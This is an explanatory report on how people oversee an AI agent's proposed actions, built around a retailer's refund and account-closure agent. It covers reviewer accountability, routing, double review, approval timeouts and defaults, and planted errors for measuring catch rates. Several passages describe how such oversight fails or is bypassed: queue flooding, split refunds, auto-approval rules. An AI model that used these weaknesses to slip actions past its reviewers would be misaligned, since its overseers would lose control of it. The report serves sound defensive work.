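A named reviewer may answer sooner without looking more carefully. Several experiments on accountability have used a simulated cockpit in which an automated aid announces most events but misses some, and occasionally gives a wrong instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer errors when the aid failed in these ways if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an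 Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task with 52 students. Those whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability removed the difference.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern in students and pilots. Those who felt accountable also checked the automation more often. But this may be because careful pilots tend to feel more accountable. Making pilots accountable may have had no significant effect because it is hard for an experimenter to make them feel more accountable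 than usual.

What people have to answer for also matters. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only if they know about it before they form an opinion. Their audience must also be well informed, want accuracy, have no known preference, and ask how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

Holding reviewers accountable for outcomes is also less effective when errors are rare. A reviewer who approves every small refund without opening a record will be right 99.5% of the time. The retailer can tell this reviewer from a careful one by asking which records they opened and why they were satisfied.

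Judging people by outcomes can work better than judging them by their reasoning when they regularly learn whether they were right, but refund reviewers seldom do. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time.

Accountability can also affect confidence more than accuracy. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managerial decisions, found that accountable participants were more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. Most research on accountability concerns people who answer to others for their own work, and Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, is unsure whether the older findings apply to people who work with automation. The student experiments suggest that they can, but the gain will probably be modest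 at most.

### What can go wrong with ownership

An owner may want the action to go ahead. A sales manager whose bonus depends on keeping customers has a reason to approve doubtful refunds, and the engineer who configured the agent has a reason to believe it works. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the judge responsible for a decision could leave an error uncorrected after reviewers reported it.

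Accountability may strengthen such a bias if the owner answers to someone who shares it. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite research in which people made worse decisions because they anticipated what a third party would prefer. If the sales director likes quick refunds, making the sales manager answer to that director could lower the catch rate.

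Owners may also be blamed for only one kind of error. If an owner has to explain every bad closure that went ahead but never a good one that they stopped, their safest course is to refuse anything doubtful. The catch rate and false alarms would both rise, as they do whenever a reviewer lowers their threshold for refusing. An owner who has to explain only delays has an incentive to approve doubtful closures.

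Owners may also have too little time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after certain promotions. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners have more experience than before, so lack of time is the more likely cause.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an overloaded reviewer checking 125 actions by a coding agent. The reviewer is assumed to judge the first C actions perfectly, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%. When C was 50, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the automated guard sent the reviewer 72% of all actions. At that rate, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard sent every action. This result follows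 directly from the assumed decline in reliability, so it illustrates why limiting a reviewer's load could help but can't be used to choose the limit.

Splitting work among owners can hide a pattern. If a fault in the agent affects eight closures and four owners share them evenly, each owner sees two, which could easily look like a coincidence. A shared queue has the same problem unless the software groups similar items for one reviewer. Owners can reduce the problem by recording the reason for each refusal in a common log that someone reads in full.

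Ownership records also go out of date. Meta's earlier software for suggesting reviewers relied on who had last edited the code, and often proposed engineers who had moved to other projects. The people who reviewed a change were among its top three suggestions 59% of the time. A new version, which gave most weight to how well someone knew the author's work and how many reviews they were assigned, raised this to 73%. Having worked on the same files accounted for only 5% of the new model's predictive power. These figures are based on who reviewed each change, and those people may not have been the best reviewers for it.

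### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, in Naito's summary, absorbs responsibility for an automated system without keeping meaningful control over it.

If the retailer makes a manager the owner of small refunds and has them review a random 1%, the manager will see, on average, fewer than one of the agent's 90 daily mistakes. It would be unfair to blame them for the rest. The manager could fairly answer for the sampling rate, the limit on refund amounts and the response to any errors found, if they have the power to change them. For account closures, where a person can review every case, an owner can answer for each decision if they have the records, four minutes to read them and the authority to refuse.

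A person can be blamed for a system's decisions and still feel little responsibility for them. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision-support software may weaken its users' sense of responsibility. In one of Skitka's cockpit experiments, students rated how far the automated aid let them off-load responsibility for their tasks. Those who gave higher ratings missed more of the events that the aid had missed (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). The experiment had only 39 students, and they gave their ratings after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes.

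### Sending cases to whoever is likeliest to be right

Research on routing by expertise is called learning to defer. A program estimates how likely it is to judge a case correctly and how likely a person is, then gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right. Many of these methods assume that people have unlimited time, so they would send every case to one reviewer if that reviewer were best at everything.

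Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method called DeCCaF that respects each person's capacity. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about a case. Another learns from past reviews to estimate P_ij, the probability that person j would judge case i correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to make this sum as large as possible:

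Σ P_ij × A_ij

Here A_ij is 1 if case i goes to person j and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, which may be the software, and nobody gets more cases than they have time for. Both models give more weight to costly mistakes.

Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct judgements than choosing the best person for each case in turn. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one case. Ana would be right about a simple refund 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On a difficult refund, Ana would be right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. If Ana takes the simple refund because she is better at it, Ben gets the difficult one, and they make 1.55 correct judgements on average. If they swap, they make 1.80.

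Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The published averages imply reductions of between 1% and 19% compared with random assignment across six scenarios. In the scenario with the smallest gain, DeCCaF was not reliably better than random assignment.

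The retailer would struggle to train such a system. In the experiment, the past data included about 2,900 decisions by each analyst, and roughly 6% to 11% of the applications they reviewed were fraudulent. The system could therefore learn each analyst's strengths from at least 160 frauds. If the retailer's reviewers draw items at random from the whole day's output, each would see about 20 errors in 2,900 decisions, too few to show that one reviewer is better at lost parcels and another at duplicate charges.

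Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also account for fatigue. Their method, FALCON, considers how many cases a person has already reviewed in a session when deciding whether to send another. It learns by trial and error, within limits on the share of cases that go to people. In one example, a simulated person with 100 cases to review starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after five cases, falls to 85% by about the 38th and levels off near 70%. FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on four sets of images.

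The FALCON experiments used only simulated reviewers, whose chance of a mistake depended on how many cases they had reviewed but not on how hard each case was. Their accuracy also declined much more steeply than anything in the English breast-screening data, where radiologists' detection of cancer did not fall significantly over runs of 200 mammograms. If the retailer adopted a fatigue curve that was too steep, it would take cases away from people who could still judge them well.

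Neither method considers whether the chosen person has authority over the outcome. The retailer could combine expertise with ownership by letting software choose only among people who can refuse the action. Meta tried something similar for workload, using software that took the five most suitable reviewers and moved busy ones down the list by dividing each person's score by e^(0.1 × workload). In tests on past data, the workload of the top suggestion fell by 73%. In an experiment with 28,000 engineers, it fell by only 18%, because engineers skipped less busy colleagues who seemed unsuitable. Reviews did not get faster. The retailer can rely on a workload limit only if it is binding.

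### When to add a second reviewer

A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.7 misses 30% of errors. If two such reviewers judge independently, only 9% of errors get past both. If they know about each other, each may rely on the other to find the mistakes.

Skitka compared 48 students who worked alone in the simulated cockpit with 48 pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students missed 1.85 of the unannounced events on average and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either. If two people had each independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, only about 0.6 of the six would have been missed by both. With this sample size, an improvement that large would probably have been statistically significant, but a drop of half an event might not have been.

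However, the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the first could operate the controls. The result is a reason to be cautious about adding a busy colleague to watch the same screen. It is weaker evidence about two people who each make and record a separate decision.

Training helped more than having another person present. Students told about these errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students given ordinary training. Both groups missed the same number of unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect.

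To keep two reviews independent, the second reviewer should record a judgement without seeing the first one or knowing that it exists. The value of the second review, before subtracting the cost of extra false alarms, is then

value = p × (1 − h) × h₂ × loss per error

where h₂ is the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second one catches. If h₂ is also 0.7, a second review of an account closure saves 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.7 × $2,000, or $21. At four minutes each, that is $5.25 a minute. The first review of a larger refund, chosen at random, saves $4.20 in two minutes, or $2.10 a minute. The retailer would therefore gain more from checking every closure twice than from starting on the larger refunds. A second review of a small refund would save about three cents.

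Two reviewers who follow the same guidelines are unlikely to be fully independent, as with Meta's image bank. Errors are also rarer in the second review, at about 1.6% of the closures the first reviewer approved, compared with 5% in the first review, so the low-prevalence effect should be stronger. For closures, the second review is still the better use of time if h₂ is above 0.28. The retailer can estimate h₂ by trying double review for a few weeks. At three missed errors a day, it would have about 60 to learn from after 20 days, though it would need a careful third check to find those both reviewers missed.

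An organisation that uses pairs could also choose who works with whom. Suppose two reviewers catch 90% of errors and two catch 50%. If the two strong reviewers form one pair and the two weak ones form the other, the pairs miss 13% of errors on average. If each pair has one of each, they miss 5%. With catch rates of 75% and 65%, the figures are 9.25% and 8.75%, so the choice hardly matters. *Optimizing the Pairs of Radiologists That Double Read Screening Mammograms* (2023) compared several ways of pairing radiologists using Swedish, English and Norwegian screening data. None did significantly better than random pairing. The retailer can reasonably pair its reviewers at random unless it has good evidence that they differ widely.

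### A routing procedure

The retailer could route decisions that need individual review, such as account closures, as follows.

1. Name one person as the owner of each group of decisions, such as closures in one region. The owner must be able to see the records, refuse the action and ask for a change to the agent's rules.
2. Name a deputy with the same access and authority. The software should send items to the deputy whenever the owner is away, instead of waiting to find out that nobody has answered, which the next section covers.
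3. Check for conflicts of interest before sending an item. If the owner requested the action, gains from it or is the subject of a complaint about it, the deputy decides. If the deputy has a conflict too, the item goes to someone outside the team.
4. Set a maximum load in minutes, and send anything above it to the deputy or another qualified reviewer.
5. Send a random 10% of items to a qualified reviewer other than the owner, without marking them as different.
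6. Record who received each item, when they opened it, which records they consulted, what they decided and why.

The maximum load should allow for absences. The retailer's 200 closures take 800 minutes a day. Three owners could share them at 267 minutes each, but if one were away, the other two would need 400 minutes each, more than their six-hour day. With four owners, each has 200 minutes of closures on a normal day and 267 when one is away. The spare time can go to refunds.

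Adding owners may help only temporarily if the number of decisions keeps rising. Naito calculates that if the total review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays an overload by only 2.6 years. The retailer would eventually have to send fewer closures to people or have the agent propose fewer.

Small refunds need one owner for the whole class rather than one for each refund. That person answers for the sampling rate and for what happens after an error. The software sends each sampled refund to any available reviewer.

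### Signs that routing is failing

The time before an owner opens an item and the time they spend on it reveal different problems. If items wait longer but owners spend as long on each one as before, the owners are overloaded, absent or unsure that the items are theirs. If owners open items promptly but spend less time on them, they may be rushing to clear the queue.

When items pass through several people before anyone decides, the ownership records may be out of date. If a deputy handles far more items than the owner's absences explain, the owner may be avoiding the work or may have too much of it. The retailer should also check how evenly the work is spread. Rigby and colleagues cite a study of open-source software projects in which the busiest 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews.

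An owner who never refuses anything may have a reliable agent, a conflict of interest or no real power to refuse. If a manager overrides an owner's refusals, that suggests the owner lacks power. To detect a conflict of interest, the retailer can compare the owners' decisions with those on the random 10% of items that went to other reviewers. Suppose the other reviewers catch 70% of errors with a 1% false-alarm rate. They would then flag about 4.5% of closures. If the owners flag only half that share, and 20 closures a day go to other reviewers, the retailer would need about five weeks to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, and longer to find out which owner is responsible.

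Random items are also the only fair basis for comparing reviewers. Alves and colleagues point out that a system that routes by expertise may give the hardest cases to the best reviewer, whose results would then look worse than those of colleagues with easy cases. A manager who relied on the ordinary logs might retrain or replace that reviewer.

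## Holding an action until someone responds

Even a well-chosen owner may be in a meeting, asleep or on holiday when the retailer's agent proposes to close an account. If the closure needs approval first and no answer comes, the software must hold it indefinitely, pass it to a deputy, let it go ahead, or refuse it, in which case the agent has to propose it again.

Passing the closure to a deputy only postpones the problem, since the deputy may not answer either. If nobody answers, refusing the closure or continuing to hold it harms whoever needed the account closed, while letting it go ahead harms any customer whose account the agent was wrong to close. If the developer never sets a time limit, the software will hold the closure indefinitely, which the developer may not realize.

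### Consent and exception

The distinction between waiting for approval and waiting for an objection goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. It describes ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. At the fifth level, the computer acts only if a person approves. At the sixth, it notifies the person in time to stop the action and proceeds unless they do. Aviation researchers call the fifth-level arrangement "management by consent" and the sixth-level one "management by exception".

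Management by consent and management by exception give much the same results as long as people answer every request promptly. When nobody answers, the system goes ahead with the action only under management by exception.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of those questioned strongly preferred consent to exception, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or considered the task unimportant. Letting actions proceed by default is sensible when they are unimportant but riskier when the pilot is busy, since a busy pilot is also less likely to notice one that needs stopping.

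### What pilots approved by mistake

People can miss errors even when an automated system needs their consent to act. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to notice it, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed.

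Some of the conflicts lay in the instruction itself. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) give the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other cases the instruction was sound, but the automation carried it out in a way the pilot didn't expect. Pilots were worse at detecting these conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. For example, Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. Pilots often don't check for the deletion because they never asked for it.

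The experiment had one conflict per descent, which made errors far more common than in a low-error class, so rarity is unlikely to be the main reason pilots missed them. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found poorer detection among pilots with high trust in air traffic control and among those with low trust in the automation. The second result is odd, since distrustful pilots might be expected to check more. Perhaps they had used the automation less and knew less about its behaviour.

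The retailer should show reviewers everything that an approval will set off. A reviewer who agrees to close a dormant account may not realise that the closure also cancels an unshipped order, so the screen should list the order next to the button. It should probably not display a countdown, which would add the time pressure that made pilots miss more.

### The argument for holding

If a timeout holds closures by default, a holiday, a missed message or a broken notification system can't lead to a wrong closure. If closures go ahead by default, safety depends on even the slowest reviewer answering in time. Suppose 37% of the retailer's 200 daily closures got no answer in time. Under a default of going ahead, about 74 closures a day would take effect without review. At an error rate of 5%, about four of them would be wrong, costing about $7,400.

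Holding also gives people less reason to overwhelm the reviewers. If the system approves requests that nobody answers, a fraudster can submit one at night or flood the queue with harmless requests until the fraudulent one times out. When unanswered requests are held instead, flooding the queue only causes delay, though delay still helps someone who wants to disrupt the business.

The case for holding an action until someone responds depends on the delay being harmless. Waiting to close a dormant account does almost no harm, but waiting to stop a fraud or give a patient a drug can cause harm.

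### How long an answer takes

A queue becomes slow well before reviewers run out of capacity. Suppose one reviewer clears an average of μ items an hour, and λ items an hour arrive. If λ is smaller than μ, a standard queueing model gives

mean time to an answer = 1/(μ − λ)

share of items that take longer than t hours = e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

The time to an answer includes the review itself. The table assumes a reviewer who spends four minutes on each item, or 15 items an hour, the same rate as for the retailer's account closures.

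| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Share taking over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 13 | 87% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 14.5 | 97% | 120 minutes | 61% |

Raising arrivals from 10 an hour to 14 increases the work by 40% but makes the average answer take five times as long. If a manager sees that the reviewer is idle for a third of the day and fills that time with other items, a one-hour limit that almost never expired may start to expire often.

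In the model, items arrive at random, the reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly four minutes, the mean time to an answer would be 8 minutes at 10 arrivals an hour and 32 minutes at 14. The figures also describe a queue that has been running for a long time. If the reviewer started each morning with an empty queue, waits at 14 an hour would be shorter, because a six-hour day isn't long enough for the full backlog to build up.

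For timeouts, the most important assumption is that expired items stay in the queue. The reviewer then spends time on answers that come too late, which makes the next items late as well. If the software instead removes any item that no one has started within an hour, only about 3% of items expire at 14 arrivals an hour. Reviewers should therefore never have to work through expired requests to reach live ones. Removing items helps less if the agent resubmits everything that expires, because the same work then comes back as new arrivals.

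When all four of the retailer's reviewers are working, each receives about 8 closures an hour, and an answer takes 9 minutes on average. If one is away, the other three each receive 11 an hour, the average rises to 15 minutes, and 2% of answers take over an hour. If two are away, 33 closures an hour arrive for two people who can together clear 30, and about 20 are left over at the end of the day. No timeout can fix this shortage of reviewer time, so the retailer needs either a deputy with free time or fewer closures.

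All of this assumes that someone is on duty. If the agent proposes closures around the clock, a one-hour limit will expire on nearly all of those proposed overnight. The retailer can avoid this by counting only working hours towards the limit, provided that the harm of waiting doesn't grow in the meantime.

### Stale approvals, haste and workarounds

While an action waits, the facts behind it can change. A customer whose account the agent proposed to close on Friday evening may place an order on Saturday. If one account in 200 changes in a relevant way each hour, about one in 1,000 will have changed after 12 minutes, and 27% after a 64-hour weekend. A reviewer who approves the closure on Monday morning may therefore be relying on a summary that has been out of date since Saturday.

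People are also worse at spotting a problem when a long time passes between their decision and its effect. Olson explains that pilots' memory of what they entered fades, so they no longer know what to expect from the automation. In the retailer's case, immediately before the software acts, it should compare the account with the version the reviewer saw and request approval again if anything relevant has changed. An approval should also have its own expiry time, so that an agent can't save it for later.

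A backlog gives reviewers a strong reason to hurry. At 14 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who shortens the average review from four minutes to three cuts the mean time to an answer from 60 minutes to 10. But if the catch rate for closures falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the reviewer misses two more wrong closures each day, at a cost of $4,000, and a manager who watches only response times won't notice.

Finally, people bypass holds that get in their way. A support worker can close the account by hand. Someone can split a $600 refund into three that each fall below the approval limit. Users of coding agents write standing rules that let commands run without a prompt. In the survey of airline pilots, substantial numbers complained that overriding automation was too easy, too difficult or both. A hold needs an official way to get urgent actions through, with a named person who answers quickly and a record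 of each use, or people will find their own way and leave no record.

### A drug alert that worked too well

The best evidence on the drawbacks of holding an action comes from a randomised trial of a drug alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but taking it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. Strom and colleagues published the trial in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in detail in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*.

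The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist followed the usual practice of phoning any clinician who ordered both drugs for a patient. In the other group, the ordering software blocked the second drug until the clinician called the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

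The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. After 57% of 194 alerts, they did not reorder it within ten minutes. In the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them, the figure was 13.5% of 148. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though a difference remained at the end.

The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the alert group had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The alerts in that group concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that none of the four came to harm as a result. The board had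 at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it considered withholding the alert from the control group unethical.

The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm. It mainly measured whether clinicians reordered the drug, and it didn't establish how many bleeds the alert prevented. Four delays are also too few for a precise estimate of the risk. Still, they show that a block can cause unintended failures even when there are two official ways around it.

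The delays may have depended on who had to make the call. In the control group, the pharmacist contacted the clinician, but the alert required the clinician to contact the pharmacist, and a busy doctor could close the window and forget. If that explains the delays, a hold is safer when the software sends the case to a reviewer and keeps reminding someone that it is unresolved, though the trial didn't test this.

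In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* (CPOE is the computerised ordering of drugs and tests), Strom himself recommends such blocks only where there is no alternative, for example when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The combination in the trial was less clear-cut, since according to Penn Medicine some 300 patients a year at its hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

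### What banks do with unanswered cheques

Long before AI agents existed, banks had rules for what to do when a customer doesn't reply. In a service called positive pay, a business sends its bank a list of the cheques it has written. The bank checks each cheque presented for payment against the list and asks the business about any that don't match. The business has until a cutoff time to tell the bank whether to pay the cheque or return it unpaid.

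Under Chase's *Fraud protection services*, the bank returns every questioned cheque if the business doesn't answer. HBT Bank's *Decisioning Positive Pay Exceptions* sets the same default, with a noon cutoff. Boston Private's *Account updates & company news* lets the customer choose the default on the enrolment form. It also announced a later cutoff to give customers more time, which can reduce the number of unanswered items.

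Reverse positive pay, a related service, can have the opposite default. The business sends no list and checks the cheques itself. Under NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* (2025), every cheque the business has written appears online for a decision between 8:30 and noon, and the bank pays any that the business hasn't rejected by then.

Each default suits the cheques being reviewed. Under positive pay, the bank asks only about cheques that don't match, so a fair share of them may be fraudulent. Under reverse positive pay, the business reviews all its cheques, and nearly all of them are good. If the bank returned these whenever the business didn't respond, suppliers could go unpaid because one employee was out sick.

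The default can also depend on the direction of the payment. According to CBNA's *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, if a business doesn't respond in time, the bank returns flagged cheques and electronic withdrawals but accepts flagged electronic deposits. A business loses much less by accepting a doubtful deposit than by paying out on a forged cheque.

### When a government doesn't answer

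Lawmakers face the same choice when deciding what happens if an agency doesn't answer an application in time. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, a business that gets no answer in time is generally treated as authorised. Countries may set a different rule where an overriding public interest, including the interests of third parties, justifies it. In the United States, a company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold.

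Since 2014, a request to a French authority has generally counted as accepted if the authority doesn't respond within two months. Before then, silence meant refusal. The new rule has a long list of exceptions, including most requests for money, for which silence still means refusal, much as it does for a mismatched cheque.

Treating silence as approval puts pressure on the authority to answer and protects applicants from being ignored. But it doesn't add staff, so an overloaded office will approve some applications that nobody has read. Treating silence as refusal at least gives the applicant a decision to challenge, which an endless wait does not. When a request expires, the retailer can do the same by telling the person who needed the action and explaining how to appeal or resubmit the request.

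### Guidance for AI agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes some of the most specific advice on timeouts for agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own. Medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is kept informed, which is close to management by exception. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval.

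For the approval tier, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends waiting for a defined time, then escalating to a second reviewer or a manager, and finally using a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". It warns that without a timeout, agents stall indefinitely. The developer has to decide how long to wait.

In the same guidance, the workflow holds an action by issuing a token and pausing. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with the answer. If no answer arrives before the timeout, the workflow moves to its escalation step. AWS's Bedrock Agents service has a confirmation feature, but the developer's own application has to provide the timeout and the escalation.

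Other parts of the software can impose time limits that nobody chose as a review policy. On AWS's AgentCore service, an agent that stops responding to health checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes. AWS therefore advises developers to run the wait separately. It also suggests using short-lived links to send evidence to reviewers who lack access to the approval system. If such a link expires before the hold ends, the reviewer can no longer open the evidence needed to decide.

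Other companies have built similar pauses. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare several of them in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues find that in all these systems the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

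They also report that users don't always want to work this way. In Anthropic's measurements, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. They moved from consent towards exception, as the busy pilots in the survey said they themselves would. The additional interruptions suggest that these users were still paying attention, but don't show whether they stopped the right actions.

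AWS recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer answered, and monitoring the length of the approval queue. For the retailer, a lengthening queue is an early warning, because the share of expired requests rises only once people are already waiting too long. If a customer's closure request expires and a support worker then carries it out by hand, the hold is only adding a step. A sudden drop in requests can mean that someone has found a way around the hold.

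### Choosing the default and the time limit

The choice of default depends on two losses. One comes from letting a wrong action through, and the other from refusing a correct one. If p is the share of unanswered actions that are wrong, refusing is the cheaper default when

p × loss from a wrong action > (1 − p) × loss from refusing a correct one

For the retailer's three classes, this gives the following limits.

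| | Small refunds | Larger refunds | Account closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Loss per error | $30 | $300 | $2,000 |
| Refuse by default if refusing a correct action costs less than | $0.15 | $6.12 | $105 |

Refusing a valid small refund is sure to cost more than 15 cents, if only because the customer will contact support, so small refunds should go ahead when no one responds. Unanswered closures should be refused, because refusing a correct one usually does little harm, since the agent can propose it again the next day. For larger refunds, the choice is close if a wrong refusal costs about $5 of someone's time, but a lost customer would cost far more, which would favor letting the refund go ahead.

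As with the banks, the answer changes if software selects what to hold. If a filter picks out larger refunds of which 10% are wrong, refusing is the better default whenever a wrong refusal costs less than $33. The error rate in the formula should come from the requests that go unanswered, which may differ from the rest because reviewers may put off the hard ones.

For the time limit, the retailer should start with the latest moment at which an answer is still useful, and then check whether its reviewers can meet it. Rearranging the queueing formula gives the most arrivals per hour that one reviewer can handle if no more than a share x of answers may take longer than T hours:

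λ = μ − ln(1/x)/T

A reviewer who clears 15 closures an hour can answer 99% of them within an hour only if no more than about 10 arrive each hour. For a half-hour limit, fewer than 6 can arrive each hour. If the retailer can't keep arrivals that low, shortening the limit will cause more requests to expire without speeding up decisions.

The deputy should get the request well before the final limit. At 10 requests an hour, 95% of answers come within 36 minutes. An owner who hasn't answered by then is increasingly likely to be away, and passing the request on then leaves the deputy 24 minutes of the hour. Once the deputy has it, the software should withdraw it from the owner, so that neither leaves it to the other.

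Holding an action can do more harm than taking it. Suppose the agent detects that a thief has taken over a customer's account and is ordering $200 of goods an hour. If the agent is right 95% of the time, waiting an hour for approval to freeze the account costs $190 on average. Freezing it immediately costs perhaps $20 if the agent is wrong, or $1 on average. The retailer should let the agent freeze the account at once, because a person can lift the freeze, and require approval only for closing the account permanently.

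This approach works when a small, reversible step can stop the harm from growing, but not for a patient who needs a drug today and could bleed if the drug is wrong. When neither acting nor waiting is safe, no default is good enough, so the organisation has to keep someone on duty who can answer in time.

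## Checking that reviewers still catch errors

A reviewer who answers every request on time may still be approving the wrong ones, and managers can't tell from the figures they usually watch. Suppose 2% of the retailer's larger refunds are wrong. A reviewer who catches every error and wrongly flags 1% of the correct refunds will approve 97% of the total, and so will a reviewer who catches no errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct refunds. Claude Code's users also approve 97% of their prompts, and Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out how few of them people stop.

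To measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, the retailer needs either items whose right answer it already knows or a second, independent review of the same items. The speed of the queue doesn't measure this, since careless reviewers can clear it as quickly as skilled ones.

### What planted errors can measure

Planting errors is an old idea. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and industrial inspectors more efficient.

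If reviewers catch a share h of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(h × (1 − h)/n)

If reviewers catch 175 of 250 planted refunds each week, their catch rate is 70%, give or take 6 points. That is precise enough to notice a fall to about 58% from one week to the next. Detecting a smaller fall, from 70% to 66%, would take about four months with planted refunds, compared with nearly two years with real errors.

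The results for one reviewer are much less precise. Each of the five reviewers would see 50 planted errors a week, which gives a margin of error of 13 points. The scores of two equally good reviewers would differ by 10 points or more in over a quarter of weeks.

Airports have the most experience with this. Their Threat Image Projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these plants, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. It grows with the number of plants according to the Spearman–Brown formula,

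r₂ = k × r₁/(1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where r₁ is the current reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many plants. If 100 plants give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 0.82. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication and recommend at least 0.8 when a poor score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 plants per screener. The retailer's reviewers would each see that many in a little over four weeks, though the number needed depends on how much they differ from one another.

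The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the plants had nearly 50% higher odds of passing these tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones. Plants are therefore a good way to compare reviewers or follow a trend, but reviewers who catch 70% of plants may catch a lower share of real errors.

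A short separate test can also help compare reviewers. Peltier and Becker found a correlation of 0.67 between students' accuracy when half of the displays held a target and their accuracy when a tenth did. The retailer could give a new reviewer 50 refunds, half of them wrong, and learn something within two hours about how well that person will find rare errors.

### Making plants realistic

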